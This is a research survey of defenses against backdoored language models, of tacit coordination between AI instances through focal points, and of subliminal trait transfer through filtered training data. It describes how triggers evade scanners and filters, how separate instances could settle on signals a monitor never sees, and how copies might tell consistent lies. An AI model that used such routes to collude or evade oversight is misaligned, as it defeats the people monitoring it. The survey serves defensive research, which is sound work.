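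In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, with 8 billion weights, whose developers had planted a three-word Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. The phrase worked 99% of the time in the right order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and 70% of the time fully reversed. Shuffling the pieces of the three words together destroyed the effect. The model apparently recognizes each word and then checks, more or less, that all three are present.

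This looseness helps a scanner, which doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner recovered a phrase that looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws. The same looseness lets variants of the trigger get past a filter that blocks one exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, which would remove the scanner's advantage.

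### Reading the trigger from the weights

Sampling requires running a model that may be malicious, which Khilar's method avoids. The method needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, and about half a dozen ordinary fine-tuned versions of that trusted model for comparison.

The first step is to subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect's. The difference, Δ*W*, is everything the fine-tuning changed. If the model learned to watch for a particular token, the weights that process that token early on should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. So for each token *k* in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the numbers *x*(*k*) that represent it at a given layer (one stage of the model's processing), as measured in the trusted model, and computes

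σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖,

the size of the change that the fine-tuning made to the layer's response to that token.

Ranking tokens by σ alone is nearly useless. Any fine-tuning of the same model affects some tokens more than others, and the σ scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses the clean versions to find the normal mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token, and ranks tokens by

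*z*(*k*) = [σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)] / *s*(*k*).

The method scores each token by its highest *z* across the early layers and returns the highest-scoring token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens. In the three cases where Khilar compared the two rankings, *z* found the trigger every time and σ never did. The closings of letters showed the same need for a baseline, since the monitor could do nothing without knowing how innocent writers close their letters.

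With the rule fixed in advance, the method recovered part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model. Against attackers who knew how it worked and trained their models to evade it, it recovered none of 16 in one experiment and neither of 2 in another. In the second experiment, the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in those models, so a method that returned ten candidates might have caught it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would raise.

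These models all had at most half a billion weights and learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites a different weight-reading detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. These results give little reason to expect 14 out of 14 on the much larger models that companies use.

Some backdoors may be undetectable by any such method. Khilar summarizes proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could find, even with access to all the weights. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. For backdoors planted by training on poisoned examples, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if ordinary training can teach a model to recognize a trigger, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct that trigger. If Kaneko is right, the failures against informed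 attackers come from the particular method used, and a better one may exist.

### Triggers defined by a topic or situation

A topic has no fixed wording, which makes both approaches harder to apply. There may be no recurring string for the model to leak and no single token that stands out in its weights. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the memorized-poison scanner on a topic backdoor they had trained, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned examples. Even knowing the bad behavior may not be enough to find the trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the planted behavior to the kind of situation that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

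But a topic has neighbors, and a random string doesn't. Haselhorst and colleagues make use of this in activation-matched finetuning. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns how the suspect processes everyday requests, but it has no examples from which to learn the hidden behavior. They then run both models on a wider collection of prompts and score each prompt *x* by how far the two disagree. One version of the score is

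*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos[*h*<sub>copy</sub>(*x*), *h*<sub>suspect</sub>(*x*)]),

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process alike scores close to 0.

In the main example, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. The test collection had 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind of prompt would set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both ranked near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

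All eight backdoored models in the study produced rankings well above chance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.17, the four models with topic or situation triggers scored between 0.62 and 0.78, and a model with a fixed tag scored 0.40. Two models with arbitrary strings as triggers scored 0.80 or more, but the prompts that revealed them were harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues compared those two with a relative of the original model. Models that learned separately to refuse harmful requests will respond to them differently even without a backdoor, so some of that score may be unrelated to the backdoor.

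The method also depends on choosing some prompts close to the trigger, whether by luck or foresight. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That seems reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less clearly so for one that combines unrelated conditions. One of their models, for example, gives slanted political answers only to people who mention working for the federal government and ask about policy. Triggers that depend on an agent's tools or permissions are even harder to anticipate. As Matsuoka points out, testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a different system.

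An attacker who knew about this method had a harder time than Khilar's attacker did. When Haselhorst and colleagues added a training penalty to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's, the Harry Potter trigger worked only 13% to 48% of the time. They tested only one backdoor and one kind of penalty, so a cleverer attacker may well do better.

### Noticing that a trigger has fired

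A defender who cannot find a trigger in advance may still notice when somebody uses it. This is easier in one respect, because the attacker supplies the trigger. But the defender has to watch every prompt, and the first use may do the damage.

Kulumba and colleagues trained activation probes to tell French from English at each layer of their model, then ran them on prompts containing the three-word Latin trigger. The probes classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. But corrupting the last token's activations at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's signal was present throughout. The early layers had combined the three words into an internal signal that did not resemble French, and the last layer converted it to French. A monitor that searched the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the signal.

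*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require guessing what the signal looks like. It tests whether the model reached its answer by the same internal route as it does on examples the defender trusts. The method nudges the model's weights slightly, many times, and records how improbable the model's answer becomes after each nudge, for both the new prompt and the trusted examples. If two answers depend on the same weights, their probabilities should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between the new prompt and the trusted examples, and a low score raises an alarm.

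One reason to expect this to work is that a backdoor must not spoil the model's ordinary performance, or the owner will notice. The backdoor should therefore rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers, and nudges that disturb it should barely affect answers on the trusted examples. In practice, the backdoor and ordinary performance are only partly separate.

On a model with a fixed trigger phrase, four detectors that compare activations with normal ones did well, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 0.97, and the correlation method scored 1.00. The gap was much larger when the trigger depended on context. Each prompt included a short biography, and the model misbehaved if the biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76, some no better than guessing, while the correlation method scored 0.98. The correlation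 method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to make triggered activations look normal.

These are the most encouraging results for context-dependent triggers, though the language models had only 2 to 8 billion weights. The method needs trusted examples and takes far more computation than reading activations once, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check prompts that a less computationally demanding monitor has already flagged. Because real triggers are rare, most of its alarms could still be false.

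### Removing the behavior

Finding a trigger does not remove the backdoor. Khilar trained the backdoored models further on clean data, which is the usual remedy, but after a full pass through the data the trigger still worked 99% of the time. Khilar also restored the original values of all the weights in which the method had found traces of a trigger, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The traces show what the model learned to react to, but the mechanism that produces the reaction extends beyond those weights.

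Once the scan had returned a token such as "ledger", Khilar used a cruder fix and deleted that token from every prompt before the model received it. Across six backdoors, this cut the trigger's average success rate from 100% to 5%, compared with 10% for a careful edit of the weights. An input filter can work here because the defender now knows which word to match. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, but those questions were all about capital cities, and deleting "ledger" might hurt answers to accounting questions. A topic trigger has no single word to delete, so the defender would have to block the topic or retrain the model on it.

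Some researchers try to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* cuts out parts of the network, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* relies on internal mechanisms that an unknown backdoor shares with one the defender has planted. Without the trigger, however, nobody can check whether the treatment worked by giving the model the trigger and seeing how it responds. In the sleeper-agent experiments, training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behavior made the backdoors harder to detect. A model that behaves perfectly after treatment may therefore have lost its backdoor, or the backdoor may now respond to a narrower set of inputs.

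## How can AI instances settle on the same signal without communicating?

Somebody has to plant a backdoor, but two instances (separate running copies) of an AI model can make the same choice without anybody arranging it. They can do this if each picks the option it expects the other to find obvious. Such an option is called a focal point, or a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling, who described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

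### Schelling's puzzles

In Schelling's opening example, a man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed on where to meet. Each will go where they expect the other to go, so they need a place that each is sure the other also finds obvious. The lost and found might work if the store has only one.

Schelling (1980) tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people. When they had to match a partner on heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When they had to match on any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. When they had to meet somebody in New York without knowing where or when, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while four others each chose a different crossroads.

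The Grand Central answer depended on who was asked. In Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), Schelling recalled that many of the respondents were Yale students in the 1950s. Most men and women in New England then went to separate colleges and met in New York for dates, and their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer.

The gain over chance is easy to calculate. If two people each name a random number from 1 to 100, they match 1% of the time. If each independently names the same obvious number with probability 0.6, they both name it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Accidental matches on the other 99 numbers add less than 0.2 percentage points, so they match about 36% of the time. In general, if *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of option *i*, the chance of a match is

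*A* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>².

Coordinating is harder for larger groups. If four people each choose the obvious number with probability 0.6, all four choose it only 13% of the time.

When two instances rely on a focal point, a monitor has no agreement to intercept. The Americans learned the Winds Code from the message that set it up, but the instances never send such a message. They may run on different computers and have no contact before they choose a signal. Their shared context is whatever training made obvious to them, so even a complete record of their communications would not contain it.

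### Language models in the same kind of game

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this in language models, reported in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question came in three versions. In "pick", the model simply chose an option. In "guess", it guessed what a partner had chosen. In "coordinate", both partners were rewarded if they chose the same option.

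The main comparison used seven models with downloadable weights: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Each answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders. The score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options gives 5.

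| Average score | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The two model columns each cover a single family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models kept up with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. (The paper's text also has people beating the single families on those two tasks in Nottingham, which is hard to square with these averages.)

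The "pick" rows are the most useful for a defender. People chose almost at random when simply picking an option, and converged only when they had a reason to. The models agreed nearly as much without a partner to match as with one. Their success therefore seems to come more from similar habits than from working out what a partner would do.

Models also choose differently from people. When asked to match on one of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. When people had to guess a partner's choice among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most said 2000. Models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which works as a focal point if all the partners notice it, but people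 rarely do.

A human monitor who relies on their own sense of what is obvious may therefore look for the wrong option. Aharon and colleagues measured this mismatch by mixing people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. On the "coordinate" questions, the mixed group scored lower than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

### What raised and lowered coordination

Reminding the models of a shared culture helped most. When Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partners came from the city in question, Qwen's "coordinate" score in Amsterdam rose from 1.92 to 2.80 and Llama's from 2.24 to 2.59. The gains in Nottingham were smaller on average, but nearly every answer to the question about times became Saturday night. The reminder did not help with the five places, but when advised to choose the option most unlike the others, the models switched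 almost unanimously to Ontario, the only place outside the United States.

A general explanation of what makes an option stand out had little effect on the pooled models and lowered both families' "coordinate" scores in Nottingham. More reasoning did not help either. The larger GPT-oss model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner whose list may be in a different order.

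Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players divide disks on a board without communicating. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Two people together earned about 51 points, a person and the larger GPT-oss model earned about 61, and a person and the smaller GPT-oss model earned about 47. Model size therefore helped, but extra reasoning again did not.

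In a third experiment, models used maps to predict where searchers had found 65 missing hikers. Prompting the models to consider landmarks and likely routes reduced the average error by only 11 meters overall, but by 170 meters in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a notable feature. GPT-5.5 was shown the true location when it made that judgment, so a rescue team could not have known in advance which cases would benefit. The experiment is also weak evidence about covert signals, because a lost hiker is not trying to match a model's prediction.

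### Copies of one model and models from different families

Using a single model family raised scores in the Amsterdam and Nottingham games because the answers varied less. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this effect more directly by asking 16 models open-ended questions, such as naming a city, with 50 separate calls per question and no shared memory.

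| Chance of the same answer | Copies of one model | Two different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for an answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Asked to match | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Asked to differ | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Two copies of the same model match more often than two different models, which still match much more often than two people. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made no significant difference on average. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) also found in *For Your Eyes Only* that isolated instances coordinated less well across model families than within them, and that most models did much worse when told to avoid obvious signals.

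These gaps are one reason to consider mixing model families as a defense. They also suggest that defenders should find out what is obvious to a model by querying that model, since a different one will often give a different answer.

The bottom row of the table shows the drawback of similarity. Copies have trouble making different choices, but many joint projects require participants to do different jobs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games against copies of themselves. A score of 0 matched a standard game-theory benchmark for players who cannot communicate, and 1 matched the best joint result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of seven types of game. But when the players had to choose different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result.

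Coordination was also much weaker in games with four to six agents. When each agent had three actions, most models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left their two strongest models out of these games because of the cost, so the results may well understate how well the best models can coordinate in a group.

### Would deployed agents do this?

The researchers helped the models a great deal by listing the options and telling them that a partner faced the same choice and that matching would be rewarded. An agent working in a company gets none of this help. To use a focal point against the company, it would need to share an aim with another agent and realize that the other agent exists and faces the same choice.

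Choosing the same signal is not enough for two instances to communicate. If both always choose 37, neither learns anything from seeing it. The sender has to vary its choice according to what it knows, and the receiver has to find the same meaning for each choice obvious.

In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a model chose between two equally good options, Alpha and Beta, for a hospital that needed to match another hospital's choice. The model chose Alpha, reasoning that people tend to converge on the first option. This looks more like real work than naming a number does, but the difficulty remains because the scenario still gave the model a coordination problem to solve.

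Two agents may choose the same signal without thinking about each other. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), a study of how models reason about what other players know, found that some matches came from shallow rules of thumb, especially among models that did poorly overall. So if two agents make the same odd choice, a defender should suspect a shared habit before collusion.

*Looking Inward* (2024) raised the more worrying possibility that two copies of a model, questioned separately, could tell consistent lies without exchanging any message, because each works out what the other would say. Its researchers trained models to predict their own behavior, but this did not improve performance on a Schelling-point test. That result offers little reassurance now, because it is two years old and the stronger models in the newer games coordinate well.

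Copies of a current model seem able to match on a single choice, but they seem much less likely to carry out a long plan using only focal points. If two copies match 72% of the time at each step and the steps are independent, they match on all of the first ten steps less than 4% of the time. Agents that see each other's actions could correct some mistakes, but even agents that can communicate have difficulty working together. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that coordination becomes much harder when agents in a large group depend on one another's work.

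### Asking fresh instances

Any fresh instance of the model can help a defender find a focal point. The defender gives many instances the same options, asks each to match a partner's choice, and counts the answers. This method can't uncover a secret key if the instances being questioned don't have it.

The survey does not have to be large. If each instance has a 5% chance of giving a particular answer, a survey of 50 instances has about an 8% chance of missing that answer, and a survey of 100 has less than a 1% chance. If 60% of instances prefer an answer, a survey of 100 will usually estimate that share to within ten percentage points. The method does not work for a backdoor, which a fresh copy reveals only when somebody supplies the trigger. It also does not work for conventions that develop through repeated interaction, since separate groups of agents settle on different ones, according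 to *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026).

Models' answers depend heavily on whether they are asked to match a partner. When Ballestero and colleagues asked only for a positive number, 5.8% of the models' answers were 1. When they asked the models to match a partner, 78.8% of the answers were 1. A defender who asked only the first question would have ranked 1 as the fourth most likely choice.

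Asking both questions also shows how strongly a choice suggests that an instance is trying to match. On those figures, an instance trying to match is about 13.6 times as likely to choose 1 as one simply naming a number, so a 1 provides nearly 4 bits of evidence. If one agent in a thousand is trying to match, reaching even odds takes 10 bits, and three independent choices with the same ratio would provide more than that. The shares pool 16 models, so a defender would have to measure the ratio for the model in use. The choices would still not show what the agents wanted to achieve by matching.

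For some choices, a monitor has no reason to suspect two agents just because they give the same answer. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, an experiment posted on a website in November 2026, asked 40 fresh instances of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 100, and all 40 said 37.

The same experiment showed that a survey has to reproduce the agents' surroundings as well as their instructions. When the instances had to give a number that few others would choose, most looked for a source of randomness and derived a number from the session identifier, a label for the run. All 40 had the same identifier, and 18 of them arrived at 60. When each instance had a private token instead, their answers spread out about as well as dice rolls. A survey run under a different identifier could have missed the cluster at 60.

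## How can training data pass on a trait that no reader can see in it?

Copies of a model often make the same choices because they had the same training. This similarity also lets one copy pass a trait to another through training data that never mentions the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, named it subliminal learning and published it in *Nature* in 2026. It matters because AI companies often train models on text that other models wrote, and filtering that text for unwanted content does not stop the transfer.

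### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student then named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also passed on traits. In a more worrying version, the teacher was a model trained to behave badly across many topics, and its number lists made the student behave badly too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

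The usual control is a student trained on lists from a teacher that had no special instruction. This rules out that training on numbers alone makes a model favor owls. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to particular questions. Transfer fell sharply, so the students had not simply learned from a few "owl numbers" that appeared too often. The researchers found no transfer when the student came from a different base model than the teacher.

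The shuffling result does not hold for every model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced each of the teacher's numbers with a random one, drawn to match how often the teacher began a reply with that number. These artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small models called Pythia, and 5% to 36% in a second family, OLMo. Where frequencies carry the signal, a defender could in principle detect it by counting, as with the closings of letters, given enough lists from the same model without the trait.

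### Why numbers can carry a preference

A model uses many of the same weights to write numbers and to write about animals. An instruction to love owls changes the model's activations, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model that starts with the same weights and trains on those numbers can learn to match them by making the same internal change, which also gives it the preference for owls.

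Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work out the mathematics for a simple case. They represent the trait as a small vector Δ added to the teacher's activations, and they train a matching vector in the student, starting from zero. Apart from sampling noise, the first training step pushes the student's vector in the direction

*F*Δ,

where the matrix *F* measures how strongly each possible internal change affects the model's predictions on the number lists. For a matrix of this kind, Δᵀ*F*Δ is never negative. The push therefore has a positive component along the trait, unless the trait has no effect on the numbers at all. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*: if both models share a starting point, one small enough training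 step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues looked for this internal change in real students in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They measured the average shift that the instruction caused in the teacher's activations, and found that training had shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote, but left the instruction in place, students trained on its numbers picked up almost none of the trait. Resetting the corresponding direction in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired behavior, so the shift explains most of the behavior, but probably not all of it.

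A single list contains very little of this signal, because each number is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. When Chen and colleagues gave the student the full probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover Δ almost exactly. With only the sampled numbers, the student was still far from recovering it after tens of thousands of lists.

In the prisoners' problem, the teacher would be Alice, the student Bob and the content filter Willie, the warden. Here the shared context is the models' common starting point, and the second meaning of the numbers is the change they cause in a model that has it. The trait can pass without any agreement or intent to communicate, and nobody has to plant anything in the data, as an attacker does with a backdoor trigger. Unlike the warden, a developer usually has the shared context, in the form of the starting weights, and can train a copy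 on the suspect data to see what happens.

### How alike the two models must be

"The same starting point" could mean either the random weights a model has before any training or the finished base model that a company then fine-tunes. Tang and colleagues separated these possibilities by pairing small models that shared some parts of their history but not others. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

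| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was by far the strongest within one finished model, but it occurred in every row more often than chance would explain. Sharing the initial random weights helped in Pythia and made little difference in OLMo. These are small models, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often followed training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability, so a company would be unlikely to keep such a student.

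Other results between model families are mixed. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a second Qwen model trained on those answers became 16.8 points better at counting letters. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Draganov and colleagues did pass preferences between families, using a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions after an AI judge had removed anything that seemed to refer to the preference. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, and that people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading them. Some transfer between families may therefore be ordinary learning from traces that the first filter missed. However, Feng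 and colleagues also found weak transfer between base models through numbers, which contain no such readable traces.

Some companies train a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry much more information than the text alone. Tang and colleagues found that this passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text contained no animals, but the probabilities included those for animal names. In a related test, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one when the researchers left those probabilities out of the training. A check on the probabilities could therefore have caught the signal, which was not in the text for a filter to find.

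### Which traits pass on

Most of the evidence concerns favorite animals and similar preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) questions even this evidence, because if every teacher favors its animal, the experiment cannot show whether the student acquired the preference or only a tendency to mention the animal. Blank and colleagues report that a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favorite animal, which looks more like a real preference.

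Traits also differ widely in how well they transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference generally transferred if adding its internal shift directly to the model produced that preference. For four animals the shift had no effect, and the students did not acquire those preferences. The bad behavior in Cloud's experiment and the letter counting show that subliminal learning is not limited to preferences. Nobody has shown that it can pass on something as complicated as a long-term plan.

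### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists are an odd kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They had one AI model write 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, then asked a teacher model instructed to love dolphins to paraphrase each one. A student model trained on these paraphrases. The teacher and student were both copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. As a control, another student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without those instructions.

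An AI judge scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed any that contained words connected to the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "fin" for the dolphin. A second judge later disagreed with about 2% of the first judge's acceptances. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases and then answered each of 50 questions about its favorite animal 200 times.

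The dolphin teacher's student chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the control student. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and less than 3 for elephants and wolves. For owls it was 3.6 points, which could have been chance.

Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher paraphrase sentences that attacked its favorite animal, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies, so faithful paraphrases were also hostile to dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points over the control, almost as much as before. The corresponding rise for eagles was 12.8 points. Hostile paraphrases from the neutral teacher made no significant difference, so the frequent mentions of dolphins did not cause the increase. The teacher also rarely softened the insults. By following up the second judge's objections, the researchers found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins,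 0.3% of those accepted.

The meaning of the sentences therefore seems to matter very little, and a filter that checks meaning is looking in the wrong place. It is less certain that no reader could find the signal. Both judges read one paraphrase at a time, but a trait could show up in word choices across thousands of them. The dolphin teacher used "your" 21 times in the unrelated paraphrases, for example, and the neutral teacher used it twice. With thousands of words to compare and about ten paraphrases of each sentence, a few gaps like that may well be chance, and Gisler and colleagues did not test them statistically. Nobody checked the paraphrases' faithfulness with human readers. (The result is also a warning to anyone who paraphrases messages as a defense, since the paraphrasing model could add a trait of its own.)

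### Filtering by influence

If reading the data doesn't help, a defender can try to measure what each example does to the model. This is called data attribution. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three versions of it on number lists, using three models and three animals for each. The most successful version, EK-FAC, approximates the score

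∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*q*),

where *z* is a piece of training data and *q* is a question about favorite animals answered with the suspected animal. Each gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which training on that text would move the weights, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for some directions mattering more than others. A high score means that training on *z* makes answer *q* more likely.

Ranking whole lists by score worked well for a preference for dogs in the 3-billion-weight Qwen model. The 30% of lists with the highest scores transferred the preference as much as the whole dataset did, and removing the highest-scoring lists brought the preference below its level in the untrained model. The separation was much weaker for elephants with the same model and method. On OLMo, ranking whole lists was almost useless except for dogs.

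Scoring individual tokens was more reliable, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many lists, and averaging over a list dilutes it. But in some cases the lowest-scoring tokens transferred the trait about as well as the highest-scoring ones. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain this, or why a method worked for one animal and failed for another, so a defender would not know when to trust the filter. The two simpler versions had no significant effect in more than a third of the tests.

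An older method usually did better than attribution on individual tokens. It trains several teachers with different favorite animals and finds the rare places where they would write different numbers. This method requires other teachers for comparison, and attribution requires a question *q* about the suspected trait, so neither is much help to someone who suspects that the data carry something but doesn't know what.

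### STIFLE

Egan and colleagues designed a method called STIFLE for this harder case. It relies on the teacher's trait affecting everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while the useful skills in the data vary from task to task. The defender takes several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each, and records the change in weights, Δ<sub>j</sub>. From these changes the defender computes their average, Δ̄, and a matrix *S* that measures how much they vary around it. The estimated direction of the trait is

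*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ̄.

Dividing the average change along each direction by its variance favors consistent changes over merely large ones. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction, which is at right angles to it. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7, and dividing by them gives 50 and 0.56, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

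Egan and colleagues first showed that animal preferences pass through eight tasks that nobody had used for this purpose:

- continuing lists of colors, people's names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals
- reasoning through mathematics problems or common-sense questions
- summarizing news articles

The researchers added the number lists and code from Cloud's work, for a total of ten tasks, and ran STIFLE with nine animals. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine tasks and subtracted it from the student's change in weights. In the results they highlight, for owls and butterflies on five tasks, some strength of subtraction removed the preference and kept task performance about the same. They had no performance measure for code, and they tested the other students only on the task each had trained on.

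The subtraction takes little work, but preparing for it takes more, because the defender needs varied datasets from one teacher and a separate fine-tuning run for each. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so the defender has to exaggerate the direction and talk to the model to find out what it does. With enough exaggeration, students began to mention the teacher's animal when asked questions such as what the capital of France is. Egan and colleagues knew which animal to count, but a subtler trait, such as a political slant, might be harder to recognize.

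Egan and colleagues tested only one model, with one light form of fine-tuning, and gave each teacher the same instruction for every task. STIFLE may miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others. They argue that such a trait is mostly harmless, since the student would not acquire it reliably. That is reasonable for a preference, but a backdoor is dangerous even though it appears only under rare conditions, and *Beyond Owls* reports that models can pass on backdoors subliminally. Egan and colleagues leave conditional traits for later work.

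*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a check that compares the student's change in weights with directions that represent particular words in the base model. The check doesn't require the training data or more than one dataset.

### Tracking the source and testing the models

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. Neither defense depends on finding anything in the data. A record of the source can reveal the shared context, much as Tokyo's set-up message did in 1941. Developers should be most careful when the model that wrote the data and the student come from the same base model. This is common because companies often use a model's own output to train it further or to train its successor.

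The record has to include the instructions the writer was following. In most of these experiments, the teacher was an ordinary model with a few extra sentences in its instructions, so testing the same model without those sentences would show nothing wrong. Keeping such records is feasible for data a company generates itself, but much harder for text from the web or a dataset that several parties have handled.

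Testing the teacher model that wrote the data finds only the traits that someone thinks to test for, and the strength of a trait in the teacher doesn't determine how much of it passes on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that praised bears either at the beginning or at the end. Both groups developed about the same preference for bears, but the teachers trained on documents with the praise at the beginning passed on much less of it.

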